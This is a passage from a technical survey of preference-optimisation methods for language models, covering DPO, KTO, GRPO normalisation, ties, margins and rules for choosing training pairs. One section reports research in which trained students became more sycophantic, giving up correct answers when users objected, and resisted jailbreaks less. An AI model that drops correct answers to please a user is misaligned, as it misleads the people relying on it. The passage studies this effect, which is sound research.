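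Most of the nine generators were also new to the experiment, so the improvement may come partly from the models themselves and not just their number. A smaller test mostly avoids this problem by mixing models already used in the single pairs. Mixing added 0.2 to 0.4 points over the average single pair for three of the models and nothing for Qwen1.5 4B, so generator diversity alone seems to help only a little.

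### Why the results conflict

Both teams used IFEval, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and problems from MATH, so the choice of benchmarks doesn't explain the disagreement. The model family doesn't explain it either, because Geng and colleagues saw gains with OLMo-2-7B-SFT, a larger model from the same family as the 1B model that gained nothing from single pairs. Training the 7B model to prefer Qwen 2.5 3B's responses to those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B raised its average on those four tests by 6.1 points, and training it on the original OLMo 2 data raised the average by 7.0. The corresponding changes for the 1B model were −0.14 and +4.80.

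A more likely cause is the strength of the rejected responses relative to the student. Two of the pairs for OLMo2-1B-SFT used rejected responses from OLMo2-1B-Instruct, the finished version of the same model. OLMo2-1B-Instruct scored 67.5 on GSM8K, against 51.9 for the student, so DPO was pushing the student away from a better version of itself. The rejected responses in the Gemma pair came from a 9B model, which was stronger still. In the only two pairs that helped, the rejected responses came from the smallest generator, Qwen3 0.6B. This pattern resembles the failure of the 72B pairings in the earlier study, and the explanation doesn't require a stylistic shortcut. Neither team tested this explanation directly, for example by training the 1B student on the Qwen 2.5 pairs that had worked for the 7B student.

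The data also differed in other ways. The rejected responses in the Qwen 2.5 pairs were slightly longer on average than the chosen ones, perhaps because small models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Curci and colleagues discarded responses that hit the limit, which also removed some obvious faults that the student could have learned to avoid.

Tuning probably accounts for some of the gap. Training on single-pair data at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ often did serious damage, and the best results frequently came at $10^{-7}$. In their first experiments, including the one with six models, Curci and colleagues tried nothing lower than $10^{-7}$, so those results may understate how well single-pair data can work. They later extended the search to $10^{-8}$. In the comparisons with the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 data, Geng and colleagues tried nothing above $5\times10^{-7}$,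 and they also tuned the number of pairs for each dataset.

The Olmo 3 models, a later generation of the same open family, were trained with this method as part of a full-scale recipe. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further imitation of Qwen3 32B's reasoning made the thinking model worse, but pairing the same responses with worse ones gave a useful signal. For the 7B instruction model, half of the main preference data preferred responses from Qwen3 32B to those from Qwen3 0.6B, and the other half came from a pool of models with a GPT judge. Mixing the two weakens any stylistic shortcut. Suppose that in one half, bullet points were 50 percentage points more common in preferred responses than in rejected ones, and in the other half they were equally common in both. Bullet points would then predict the label 62.5% of the time across the mix, instead of 75% in the first half alone. The recipe's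 success is therefore good evidence for using the method as part of a mix, but not for using a single pair of models alone.

### Habits that pass to the student

The student can become more sycophantic even when its benchmark scores rise. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions and 11 objections, such as telling the model to admit its mistake. For Olmo 3 7B, the rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO.

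Qwen3 32B gives in to such objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. A student trained only on pairs that prefer the 32B model's response to the 0.6B model's gave in 35% of the time, and reversing the labels on those pairs reduced this to 0.6%. The student moved towards the chosen model and away from the rejected one. Training only on the judged half of the data raised the rate less than half as much as training on the full dataset. Across 15 students trained on different pairs, the logarithm of the ratio between the two generators' rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the students' rates.

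Blank and colleagues found no example in the data of a model giving in to a user in this way. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and in the 11 examples where a user corrected a fact, the correction was an ordinary request. A developer reading the pairs would probably have found nothing wrong.

Safety can suffer in the same way. Qwen 2.5 3B scores an average of 57.6 for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), while the 1.5B model scores 71.1. When Geng and colleagues trained Tülu 3's SFT version to prefer the 3B model's responses over the 1.5B model's, Tülu's score fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on Tülu 3's original data also lowered it, to 79.1, so the prompts may be partly responsible. But training it to prefer the 1.5B model's responses over those of the less resistant 0.5B model left the score almost unchanged at 89.2. A developer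 can run tests like these on the two generators before creating any pairs, which takes far less work than judging every response.

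## Turning judgements into scores, pairs or groups

Once a judge has given the four bread answers marks of 9, 7, 7 and 3, the developer can pass the marks on in several formats, most of which discard some information.

| Format | What the training algorithm receives | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | A 9, B 7, C 7, D 3 | Nothing |
| Good or bad, with a threshold of 8 | A good; B, C and D bad | B and C look as bad as D |
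| Pairs | A over B, A over C, A over D, B over D, C over D | The size of each gap, and the tie between B and C |
| Group, as in GRPO | A +1.15, B +0.23, C +0.23, D −1.61 | How good the group is as a whole |

With a threshold of 5 instead of 8, A, B and C would all count as good, and A would no longer rank above B and C. The GRPO values depend only on how each response compares with its group, so marks of 7, 5, 5 and 1 would give the same four numbers.

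A developer can work out the pairs and the group values from the scores, but can't recover the scores from either. One of Song's design principles is that pairs, groups and lists preserve the structure of preferences better than single scores do. This can be true when a judge compares responses directly, because it may prefer B to C despite giving both a 7. But pairs derived from existing scores contain no information that the scores don't.

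### Predicting a score

The simplest way to use scores is regression, which trains a reward model to predict them. The loss is the squared error, so if answer A has a score of 9, predicting 6 gives a loss of 9 and predicting 8 gives a loss of 1. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, the squared error changes if every prediction rises by the same amount.

A regression model's predictions therefore keep the meaning of the original scale. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the regression models' scores typically stayed between 0 and 4, like the human ratings, so a developer could discard every response that scored below 3. The best Bradley–Terry model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on a benchmark, and were meaningful only when compared with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

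### Good and bad examples

Sometimes developers only have labels of good or bad, such as users' thumbs ratings. DPO can't use a response that got a thumbs-down unless it is paired with a better response to the same prompt.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a loss for this kind of data. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimization, after the two psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. In DPO, the rejected response acts as the reference point. KTO uses an estimate of how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference model, $z_0$, so each example can stand alone:

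$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,[\,1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))\,] & \text{for a good response} \\ \lambda_U\,[\,1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-r))\,] & \text{for a bad response} \end{cases}$$

Here $r$ is the response's log-ratio, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are the weights on good and bad examples. In the earlier DPO example, A's log-ratio rose to 2 and D's fell to −3. If $z_0$ is 1, $\beta$ is 0.1 and both weights are 1, A's loss falls from 0.5 to 0.475 and D's falls from 0.5 to 0.401. A's loss falls less because half of the rise in its log-ratio only matches the policy's general drift.

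KTO calculates $z_0$ by matching each prompt in a batch with the response to a different prompt and averaging the log-ratios of these mismatched combinations. This avoids sampling new text, which would be slow.

The weights can compensate for unbalanced data. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. With one good bread answer and three bad ones, $\lambda_D$ would be between 3 and 4.5 if $\lambda_U$ is 1. The default weights are equal, and this recommendation gives good examples at least as much total weight as bad ones, so neither fits Song's description of KTO as penalising bad outputs more strongly than it rewards good ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest favouring the bad examples only for tasks such as preventing toxic text.

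They tested the weights by discarding 90% of the good examples before training Llama 7B. With $\lambda_D$ raised to 13.3, the model still did better than one trained with DPO on all the pairs. *MR-Align* (2025) built on KTO to make reasoning models more factual.

### Splitting pairs into single labels

Ethayarajh and colleagues also split ordinary preference pairs, counting each chosen response as good and each rejected one as bad. When KTO and DPO both started from Zephyr's SFT version and used UltraFeedback, KTO scored higher on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, even though splitting pairs seems wasteful. If a developer split all five bread pairs, for example, B would count as good once, for beating D, and bad once, for losing to A.

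| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (the SFT model) | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO on pairs | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO on both responses from each pair | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO on one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO with DPO's logarithmic curve | 42.5 | 43.2 |

The last row helps separate the effect of the format from that of the algorithm. That run also used single labels but replaced KTO's curve, $\sigma$, with DPO's $\log\sigma$, and nearly all of the advantage over DPO disappeared. The shape of the loss, rather than the format, therefore probably explains most of the 13.5-point gap on GSM8K.

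The two curves weight difficult examples differently. If a good response has a log-ratio 50 below $z_0$ and $\beta=0.1$, KTO gives it less than 3% of the maximum weight. With the same $\beta$, DPO gives more than 99% to a pair whose preferred response has a log-ratio 50 below that of the rejected one. KTO's low weight is sensible if the label is wrong, but if it is right, the policy will fail to learn from the example. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore suggest DPO for clean, consistent preferences and KTO for noisy or contradictory ones.

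They support this advice with a proof that DPO's best policy can favour the response that most people reject, provided the reference model strongly favours it. If 60% of people prefer one response and $\beta=0.1$, the reference model would have to produce the other at least 58 times as often. The result is correct, but it will rarely matter at that setting.

However, KTO did only about as well as DPO on four Pythia models when GPT-4 was the judge. A version of PPO that ran on fixed data, with a reward of +1 for every chosen response and −1 for every rejected one, also matched DPO on every model except the largest, Llama 30B. Neither KTO nor this version of PPO needed to know which responses had been paired.

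### Putting strength back into pairs

DPO treats A's 6-point win over D the same as its 2-point win over B. A developer can make training account for the size of a win in several ways. In the formulas below, $d$ is the reward difference inside the DPO loss.

A soft label replaces certainty that the chosen response is better with a probability, $p$:

$$-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$$

Suppose the developer sets $p$ to 0.7 for A over B and 0.95 for A over D. The loss is lowest when $d$ is 0.85 for the first pair and 2.94 for the second, and it rises if $d$ goes beyond those values. Ordinary DPO uses $p=1$, so its loss keeps falling as $d$ grows. MMPO, which Song describes, uses soft labels of this kind.

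Another method subtracts a margin, $m$, from $d$ in the loss, which becomes $-\log\sigma(d-m)$. In the earlier DPO example, $d$ had reached 0.5 and the weight on the pair's update had fallen to 0.38. With a margin of 2, the weight would still be 0.82, because $d$ is below the margin.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* introduced a simpler version, $-m\log\sigma(d)$, which multiplies the loss by the strength of the preference, $m$. If "slightly better" counts as 1 and "much better" as 3, this has the same effect as including each "much better" pair three times.

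All of these methods depend on accurate preference strengths. If a judge overstates how much better one response is than the other, a margin or a soft label will make the policy separate the two too far.

The gains for policies look small. *HelpSteer2-Preference* trained Llama 3.1 70B on the same human preferences with ordinary DPO, the margin version and the multiplied version. The resulting models scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, with uncertainty of roughly 3 points either way, and 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0 on AlpacaEval 2. These differences are too small to show that preference strength matters, though the researchers take the multiplied version's results as a sign that it does.

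### Ties

Developers usually discard ties before DPO. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) keeps them by replacing the Bradley–Terry model with either of two older models that give ties their own probability.

The Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, assumes that a judge can't perceive differences below a threshold, $\alpha$:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2)=\sigma(d-\alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie})=1-\sigma(d-\alpha)-\sigma(-d-\alpha)$$

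Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1.1, so that two equally good responses tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. When $d$ is 2, the better response wins 71% of the time, ties 25% and loses 4%. In Davidson's 1970 model, the chance of a tie falls more slowly as $d$ grows, and is still 39% when $d$ is 2. Under either model, a tied pair such as B and C pulls $d$ towards zero.

For their translation experiments, they had a model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two closest in quality formed a tied pair. For Chinese to English, this produced about 16,000 pairs of each kind. They ran similar tests on French translation and on summaries.

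Ordinary DPO needs a winner, so it treated the slightly higher-scoring response in each tied pair as chosen. Adding these pairs made the trained model worse, but adding them with the two new losses did not. Because the responses and scores were the same, this is good evidence that recording ties is better than forcing a winner.

It is weaker evidence for keeping ties at all. The new losses only matched the quality of ordinary DPO trained on the clear pairs alone, although their models stayed closer to the reference model and judged new tied pairs more sensibly. DPO models trained only on clear pairs tended to strongly prefer one response even when the two were almost equal.

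The ties in these experiments came from automatic scores. Equal scores can also hide a real preference, because a scale with few steps can give unequal responses the same score. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators rated each response for helpfulness before comparing the two. When the ratings were equal, the annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases.

Automatic judges can also give two responses the same mark but favour one when comparing them directly. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tested models that judge recorded speech. One judge gave recordings the same whole-number mark with and without added silence in 84–86% of cases, but chose the version with added silence only about 7% of the time in direct comparisons. A tie model trained on those marks would teach the policy that the silence doesn't matter. Before treating equal marks as ties, a developer could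 have the judge compare a sample of the pairs directly.

### Margins scaled by uncertainty

A fixed margin assumes that "much better" means the same for every prompt. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, added a scale, $q$, that varies from prompt to prompt:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{d-m}{q}\right)$$

A larger $q$ makes the loss less sensitive to whether the policy reaches the margin. For example, when $d$ is 2 and $m$ is 3, the pair pushes the policy nearly six times as hard with $q=0.5$, the lowest value the method allows, as with $q=2$, the highest.

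Most prompts in the data have only one pair of responses, which is too little to estimate a separate scale for each prompt. Khorasani and colleagues therefore trained five pilot models, leaving out a different fifth of the prompts each time. They compared each pilot's reward differences on the prompts left out with the human judgements of preference strength. They then trained a small network to predict $q$ from the prompt.

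Every version uses margins, and the strongest also divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's win rates against an ordinary DPO model on 800 prompts from HelpSteer3, with a Skywork reward model as judge.

| Log-ratio | Same scale for every prompt | Learned scale |
|---|---|---|
| For the whole response | 54.75% | 55.81% |
| Per token | 56.56% | 65.31% |

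The learned scale added only about 1 point without the length adjustment but nearly 9 with it. A table that added one component at a time would not have shown this interaction. Khorasani and colleagues suggest this is because, without the adjustment, prompts whose responses vary more in length can receive a larger scale even if people are no less certain about them.

The best version had won 68.00% on another 400 prompts, but the researchers had used those prompts to select it, so 65.31% is the fairer estimate. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as judge, it scored 21.6, compared with 17.8 for a constant scale and 16.4 for DPO.

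These results are promising, but they come from one random seed, and the five pilots add considerably to the compute needed for training. It is also unclear how much preference strength contributed. SimPO, which adjusts for length but ignores strength, won 58.94% on the same 800 prompts, more than the length-adjusted version with margins and a constant scale. The learned scale may also reflect the pilots' errors, so it does not necessarily measure human uncertainty.

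### Ranking a whole list

List methods train on a ranking of several responses at once. PRO, a list method in Song's survey, repeatedly compares the best remaining response with all the others. If the rewards of the bread answers are 2, 1, 1 and −1, the model gives A a 56% chance of being the best of the four. Training raises this probability, then removes A and repeats the process with the other three. B and C are tied, so this second comparison has no single best response.

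Some list methods put more weight on mistakes near the top of the ranking. PPA trains on a smooth version of NDCG, a standard measure of ranking quality. In a common form of this measure, the first response's mark counts in full, the second's counts 63%, the third's 50% and the fourth's 43%. Swapping A and D would lower the total by 3.4 points before rescaling, while swapping A and B would lower it by 0.7. The loss therefore reflects how much better one response is judged than another, which ordinary DPO ignores.

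*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) notes that rankings can contain more information than single pairs but also bring problems with ties, inconsistent judges and cycles. A cycle can be recorded as a set of pairs but not as a ranked list.

### What GRPO's division does

GRPO calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by its standard deviation:

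$$A_i=\frac{s_i-\text{mean}(s)}{\text{std}(s)}$$

The bread marks have a standard deviation of 2.18, so A's advantage is 2.5 divided by 2.18, or 1.15.

The division removes the size of the gaps between scores, so the two reward models in the earlier example, one with closely spaced scores and one with widely spaced ones, would produce the same advantages. This can help the model with closely spaced scores, but it also magnifies noise when the responses are nearly equal. In a group of two, the advantages are always +1 and −1 unless the scores tie, so GRPO keeps no more information about how strong the preference is than a plain preference pair does.

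The division also changes how much each prompt counts. Suppose a program marks eight solutions as right (1) or wrong (0).

| Right solutions | Advantage of each right one | The same without the division |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | 0.88 |
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.38 | 0.13 |

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same calculation and finds that dropping the division shrinks the advantages about threefold when one response in eight differs from the rest, but only twofold when half the responses are right. The division therefore gives extra influence to very easy and very hard prompts.

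*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias and proposes Dr. GRPO, which leaves the division out. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out the difference for large groups. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, GRPO gives a small improvement in that probability a weight of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

This is 2 when $p$ is 50% and about 10 when $p$ is 1%, so the same small improvement counts about five times as much on the harder prompt. Dr. GRPO gives both improvements the same weight.

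Whether this is a fault depends on the aim. Dr. GRPO is better for raising the average success rate. A developer who cares more about hard problems may want the extra weight, although GRPO gives just as much to prompts that the policy already solves 99% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that a very small standard deviation can also make updates unstable.

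Dr. GRPO also removes the division by response length. Suppose two wrong answers, one of 200 tokens and one of 1,000, each have an advantage of −1. With the division, each token gets a penalty of 0.005 in the short answer but only 0.001 in the long one, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* suggests that this may partly explain why the responses of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, grew longer during GRPO training.

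Dr. GRPO addresses two separate problems, division by response length and division by the group's standard deviation. Song merges them into a single group-normalisation bias that confuses reasoning quality with length. But many open implementations of PPO also divide by length, and PPO doesn't need groups. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), Dr. GRPO also drops the KL penalty, so comparing GRPO with the full Dr. GRPO package can't isolate the effect of the standard deviation.

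Without that division, GRPO's advantage is almost the same as an older one, which compares each response's score with the average score of the others. A's mark is 2.5 above the average of all four bread answers and 3.33 above the average of the other three. With four responses, the second figure is always a third larger, so the two methods differ only in the size of their updates.

### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

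An experiment that compares ratings with pairwise preferences should use the same responses and judges for both, as *HelpSteer2-Preference* did in 2024. Annotators saw two responses to each prompt, rated each on a five-point scale, then said which was better and by how much. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could say that neither response was valid.

The researchers trained reward models from Llama 3.1 70B on each kind of judgement and tested them on RewardBench.

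| Training data for the reward model | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Pairs, order only | 91.5 |
| Pairs, with strength as a margin | 91.5 |
| Pairs, with the loss multiplied by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then pairs with the loss multiplied by strength | 93.7 |

They conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the judgements. Ratings and the best pair method scored within 0.3 points of each other on RewardBench, which supports this, since a gap that small could easily be chance with about 3,000 comparisons. But the margin version also used the strength of each preference and gained nothing from it, so how the loss uses the information matters too.

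Training on ratings and then on pairs gave the best result in the table, perhaps because the comparisons separated responses that had received equal ratings. In early experiments, the researchers also derived pairs by subtracting one rating from another, but Bradley–Terry models trained on these pairs performed worse than those trained on direct comparisons.

Other work finds advantages in asking for comparisons. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) had experts judge aesthetic quality by rating single items and by comparing pairs, and they agreed more when comparing. Their ratings varied partly because they used the scale differently, with average ratings from 2.3 to 3.65. *CriterAlign* (2026) tried to predict which of two pieces of code people would prefer. Accuracy rose from 55.0% to 61.8% when the judge compared both pieces on each criterion instead of scoring them separately.

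*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites evidence that comparisons make both people and models more sensitive to superficial traits such as length and tone. In AIR, DPO worked better on pairs that He and colleagues had built by scoring each response separately. The format that best predicts human choices may therefore not train the best policy.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* also trained policies, starting from Llama 3.1 70B. DPO used the human pairs directly. PPO and REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, used scores from the best reward model. The DPO row is for the version that multiplies the loss by preference strength.

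| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| DPO | 41.0 | 52.9 |
| PPO | 43.8 | 58.6 |
| REINFORCE | 57.6 | 85.0 |

PPO and REINFORCE also trained on fresh responses from the policy, while DPO used a fixed set, so this comparison doesn't show that scores work better than pairs. The largest gap is between the two algorithms that shared a reward model, so neither the human judgements nor the way they were turned into scores can explain it.

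The researchers suspect that REINFORCE's lead comes from how each algorithm estimates the expected score. PPO used a critic, whereas REINFORCE sampled four responses to each prompt and compared each response's score with the average of the other three. If they are right, part of the lead comes from using groups. But the two runs also had different learning rates and numbers of training rounds, so the experiment can't show how large that part is.

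## Choosing which pairs to train on

The marks for the bread question give five usable pairs, but many developers keep only one or two pairs per prompt. A common rule pairs the best response with the worst, which keeps A over D. The rule in AIR, by He and colleagues, requires a margin of 2 or 3 points and a mark of at least 8 for the chosen response.

| Pair | Chosen mark | Margin | Best against worst | AIR's rule |
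|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 9 | 2 | Drop | Keep |
| A over C | 9 | 2 | Drop | Keep |
| A over D | 9 | 6 | Keep | Drop |
| B over D | 7 | 4 | Drop | Drop |
| C over D | 7 | 4 | Drop | Drop |

The two rules have no pair in common, but A is the chosen response in every pair they keep, so they differ only in the rejected response. Training on A over D teaches the policy not to blame mould, while training on A over B and A over C teaches it not to pad an answer or leave out the explanation.

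A selection rule can also remove a prompt altogether. If a prompt's four responses were marked 7, 6, 6 and 5, pairing the best with the worst would keep one pair, the 7 over the 5, but AIR's rule would keep none.

### What DPO converges to

Pan and colleagues give a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss. It depends on how often a response appears among the chosen responses, $\pi_c$, and among the rejected ones, $\pi_r$:

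$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose there are three kinds of answer to the bread question, and the rejected answers come from the reference model.

| Kind of answer | Reference and rejected | Chosen | Best policy, $\beta=1$ | Best policy, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and brief | 20% | 60% | 60% | Over 99.99% |
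| Correct but padded | 50% | 35% | 35% | Under 0.01% |
| Wrong | 30% | 5% | 5% | Almost 0% |

With $\beta=1$, the best policy reproduces the mix of chosen answers exactly. Pan and colleagues use this case to argue that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. But they trained with $\beta=0.1$, as AIR did. At that setting, the ratio of 3 for brief answers becomes $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, and the best policy is brief almost every time, although only 60% of the chosen answers were. The formula therefore supports only a looser limit than the average quality of the chosen responses, which is that DPO can't single out a kind of answer that never appears in the data.

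They also argue that the rejected responses often matter less. Suppose 1% of the chosen answers blame mould and 1% blame yeast. In one dataset, 40% of the rejected answers blame mould and 10% blame yeast, and in another these figures are reversed. In both datasets, the larger ratio of chosen to rejected frequency is one tenth, and raising it to the tenth power gives one in ten billion. Training on either dataset therefore eliminates both errors, and if the other answers are the same, it produces practically the same policy. This no longer holds when the rejected answers resemble the chosen ones, because the ratios approach 1 and the training signal disappears.

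The proof assumes that the chosen and rejected responses are independent, but most selection rules make them dependent. AIR's rule, for example, always pairs a chosen response scored 9 with a rejected one scored 6 or 7. Most datasets also have only one pair per prompt, so each exact response appears only as chosen or only as rejected, and its ratio is either zero or infinite. The formula is more useful for kinds of answer that recur across many prompts, but even then it describes the result of training to convergence, and training usually stops much earlier.

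### When DPO turns into imitation

Another theorem in the same work covers training with fixed chosen responses and rejected ones that the policy writes as it learns. This comes close to SFT because the updates from the rejected responses cancel on average, leaving those from the chosen ones. For example, suppose the policy writes A 60% of the time and D 40%, and a single parameter controls the balance. Each rejected A moves the parameter 0.4 units towards D, and each rejected D moves it 0.6 units towards A. The average move is therefore $0.6\times0.4 - 0.4\times0.6 = 0$.

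What remains is the push towards the chosen responses, which is the SFT update, and a small penalty for drifting from the reference model:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\Bigl[-\mathbb{E}\log\pi(y_c\mid x) + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Bigr]$$

The cancellation depends on every pair having about the same weight, so the approximation fails once the policy separates some pairs much more strongly than others.

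The experiments agree with the theorem. On 4,603 prompts from the Open Assistant 2 dataset, this form of DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 19.0, and imitating the chosen responses raised it to 18.7. The two methods were also close on UltraFeedback, as described earlier. Freshly written rejected responses had no consistent advantage over fixed ones. When DPO used the worst available responses as the fixed rejected ones, it scored 20.9 after training on Open Assistant 2 and 36.5 after training on UltraFeedback, compared with 19.0 and 37.6 with fresh ones.

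A developer with good chosen responses may as well try imitation first, since it needs no sampling during training. A quality ceiling also makes the most sense for imitation, because a model has little to gain from imitating answers worse than its own.

### Better chosen responses or a wider gap

For their main experiments, Pan and colleagues collected several responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and scored them with a Skywork reward model. They sorted the responses to each prompt into five tiers, from best to worst, and trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 on different combinations, averaging three runs for each. The model scored 12.7 before DPO.

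| Chosen (average reward) | Rejected (average reward) | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best (−0.9) | Worst (−8.5) | 36.5 |
| Best (−0.9) | Low (−4.9) | 34.5 |
| Best (−0.9) | Medium (−4.2) | 34.2 |
| Best (−0.9) | High (−3.2) | 33.6 |
| High (−3.2) | Worst (−8.5) | 30.9 |
| Medium (−4.2) | Worst (−8.5) | 26.7 |
| Low (−4.9) | Worst (−8.5) | 25.8 |

Improving the chosen responses by 4.0 reward points raised the benchmark score by 10.7 points, while making the rejected responses worse by 5.3 reward points raised it by only 2.9. Per reward point, improving the chosen responses helped about five times as much.

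They report no steady trend when only the rejected responses change. That is true of Open Assistant 2, where the AlpacaEval 2 score stayed between 19.2 and 20.9. But on UltraFeedback, scores on three of the five benchmarks rose at every step as the rejected responses got worse. The effect is small but doesn't look like noise.

Improving the chosen responses while keeping the rejected ones the same also widens the gap between them, so this experiment can't separate the effect of quality from that of contrast. A second set of runs on UltraFeedback controlled the two more carefully.

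| Dataset | Average chosen reward | Average gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good chosen responses, wide gap | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| The same chosen responses, narrower gap | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| Poor chosen responses, wide gap | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| Good chosen responses, narrow gap | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| The same chosen responses, wider gap | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| Poor chosen responses, narrow gap | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

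Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap between chosen and rejected responses nearly the same added 8.7 points when the gap was wide and 7.1 when it was narrow. Widening the gap while keeping the same chosen responses added only 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in the other.

The paper also reports that a wider gap adds 3.0 to 4.6 points at constant quality, but the chosen responses in those comparisons differed in quality. Their average rewards were −2.98 and −3.56 in one comparison and −5.15 and −6.59 in the other, so part of the gain comes from quality, and 0.8 and 1.4 are better estimates of the gap's effect.

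Even the best comparison changes both responses in a pair, because if the chosen response improves and the gap stays the same, the rejected response must improve too. The gains of 7.1 and 8.7 points therefore measure the combined effect of improving both. The better rejected responses are unlikely to explain the gains, though, because worse rejected responses led to slightly better results in the tier experiment.

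### Margins and marks in AIR

AIR tested the two parts of its rule separately. It compared pairs with margins of 1, of 2 or 3, and of 4 or more, using the same number of pairs in each group.

| Advantage of margins of 2 or 3 | Average | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over margins of 1 | 1.29 | 3.35 | 0.2 |
| Over margins of 4 or more | 5.42 | 7.42 | 11.8 |

They suggest that pairs with small margins are noisy and that pairs with large margins lead to overfitting. Training on small-margin pairs reduced performance only modestly, and hardly at all on ArenaHard. Most of the improvement came from the rule against large margins.

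A separate test grouped pairs by the mark of the chosen response and kept the mix of margins the same. Training on pairs with a chosen mark of 8 or 9 gave better results than training on those with 6 or less, by 9.35 points on average, 9.22 on AlpacaEval 2 and 17.1 on ArenaHard. A pair with marks of 9 and 7 is therefore more useful than one with 3 and 1. The threshold of 8 applies only to the chosen response, but with a margin of 2 or 3, the rejected response must have a mark of at least 5.

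This agrees closely with Pan and colleagues, who found gains of 7.1 and 8.7 on AlpacaEval 2 with a different judge. The threshold also added more than the margin rule in AIR's stepwise table, so a developer who can apply only one should probably choose the threshold.

Both rules reduce the amount of training data. Margins of 0 and 1 were the most common in AIR's dataset, so a developer who requires a margin of 2 or 3 discards a large share of the possible pairs before applying the threshold.

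### How bad should the rejected response be?

A developer can get better chosen responses by sampling more of them, but under the usual rule of pairing the best response with the worst, the rejected responses also get worse. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Finding the Sweet Spot* with two versions each of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model wrote between 5 and 200 responses to every UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model called ArmoRM scored them.

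More samples did not reliably help. The AlpacaEval 2 scores of the two base versions fluctuated without clearly improving. Llama 3 8B Instruct got worse as the number of samples rose, and Mistral 7B Instruct improved slightly before declining.

To find out why, Xiao and colleagues took 200 responses per prompt and calculated the mean, $\mu$, and standard deviation, $\sigma$, of their rewards. They picked seven responses: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$. They then trained each of four models separately on each of the 21 possible pairs, producing 84 policies.

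The best results usually came from a chosen response at $\mu+2\sigma$ and a rejected one at $\mu-2\sigma$. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, this pair gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.18%, about 3 points higher than with the usual rule. Moving the rejected response to $\mu+\sigma$ lowered the win rate to 34.63%. No combination left a model worse than it was before DPO.

Training the policy to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest-scoring one gave the lowest training loss but not the best model. Xiao and colleagues take this as a possible sign of overfitting. The lowest-scoring of 200 responses may also be obviously broken. If so, the policy quickly learns to separate the pair, and the pair's weight falls before the policy has learned anything from it about ordinary answers.

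Their simpler, practical rule is to sample as many responses as the budget allows, choose the best of them all, and reject the worst of five picked at random. With this rule, scores rose steadily for three of the four models as the number of samples increased from 5 to 200. Llama 3 8B Instruct improved up to 100 samples and dropped slightly at 200.

They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$, but that is not quite right if rewards follow a normal distribution, as they assume.

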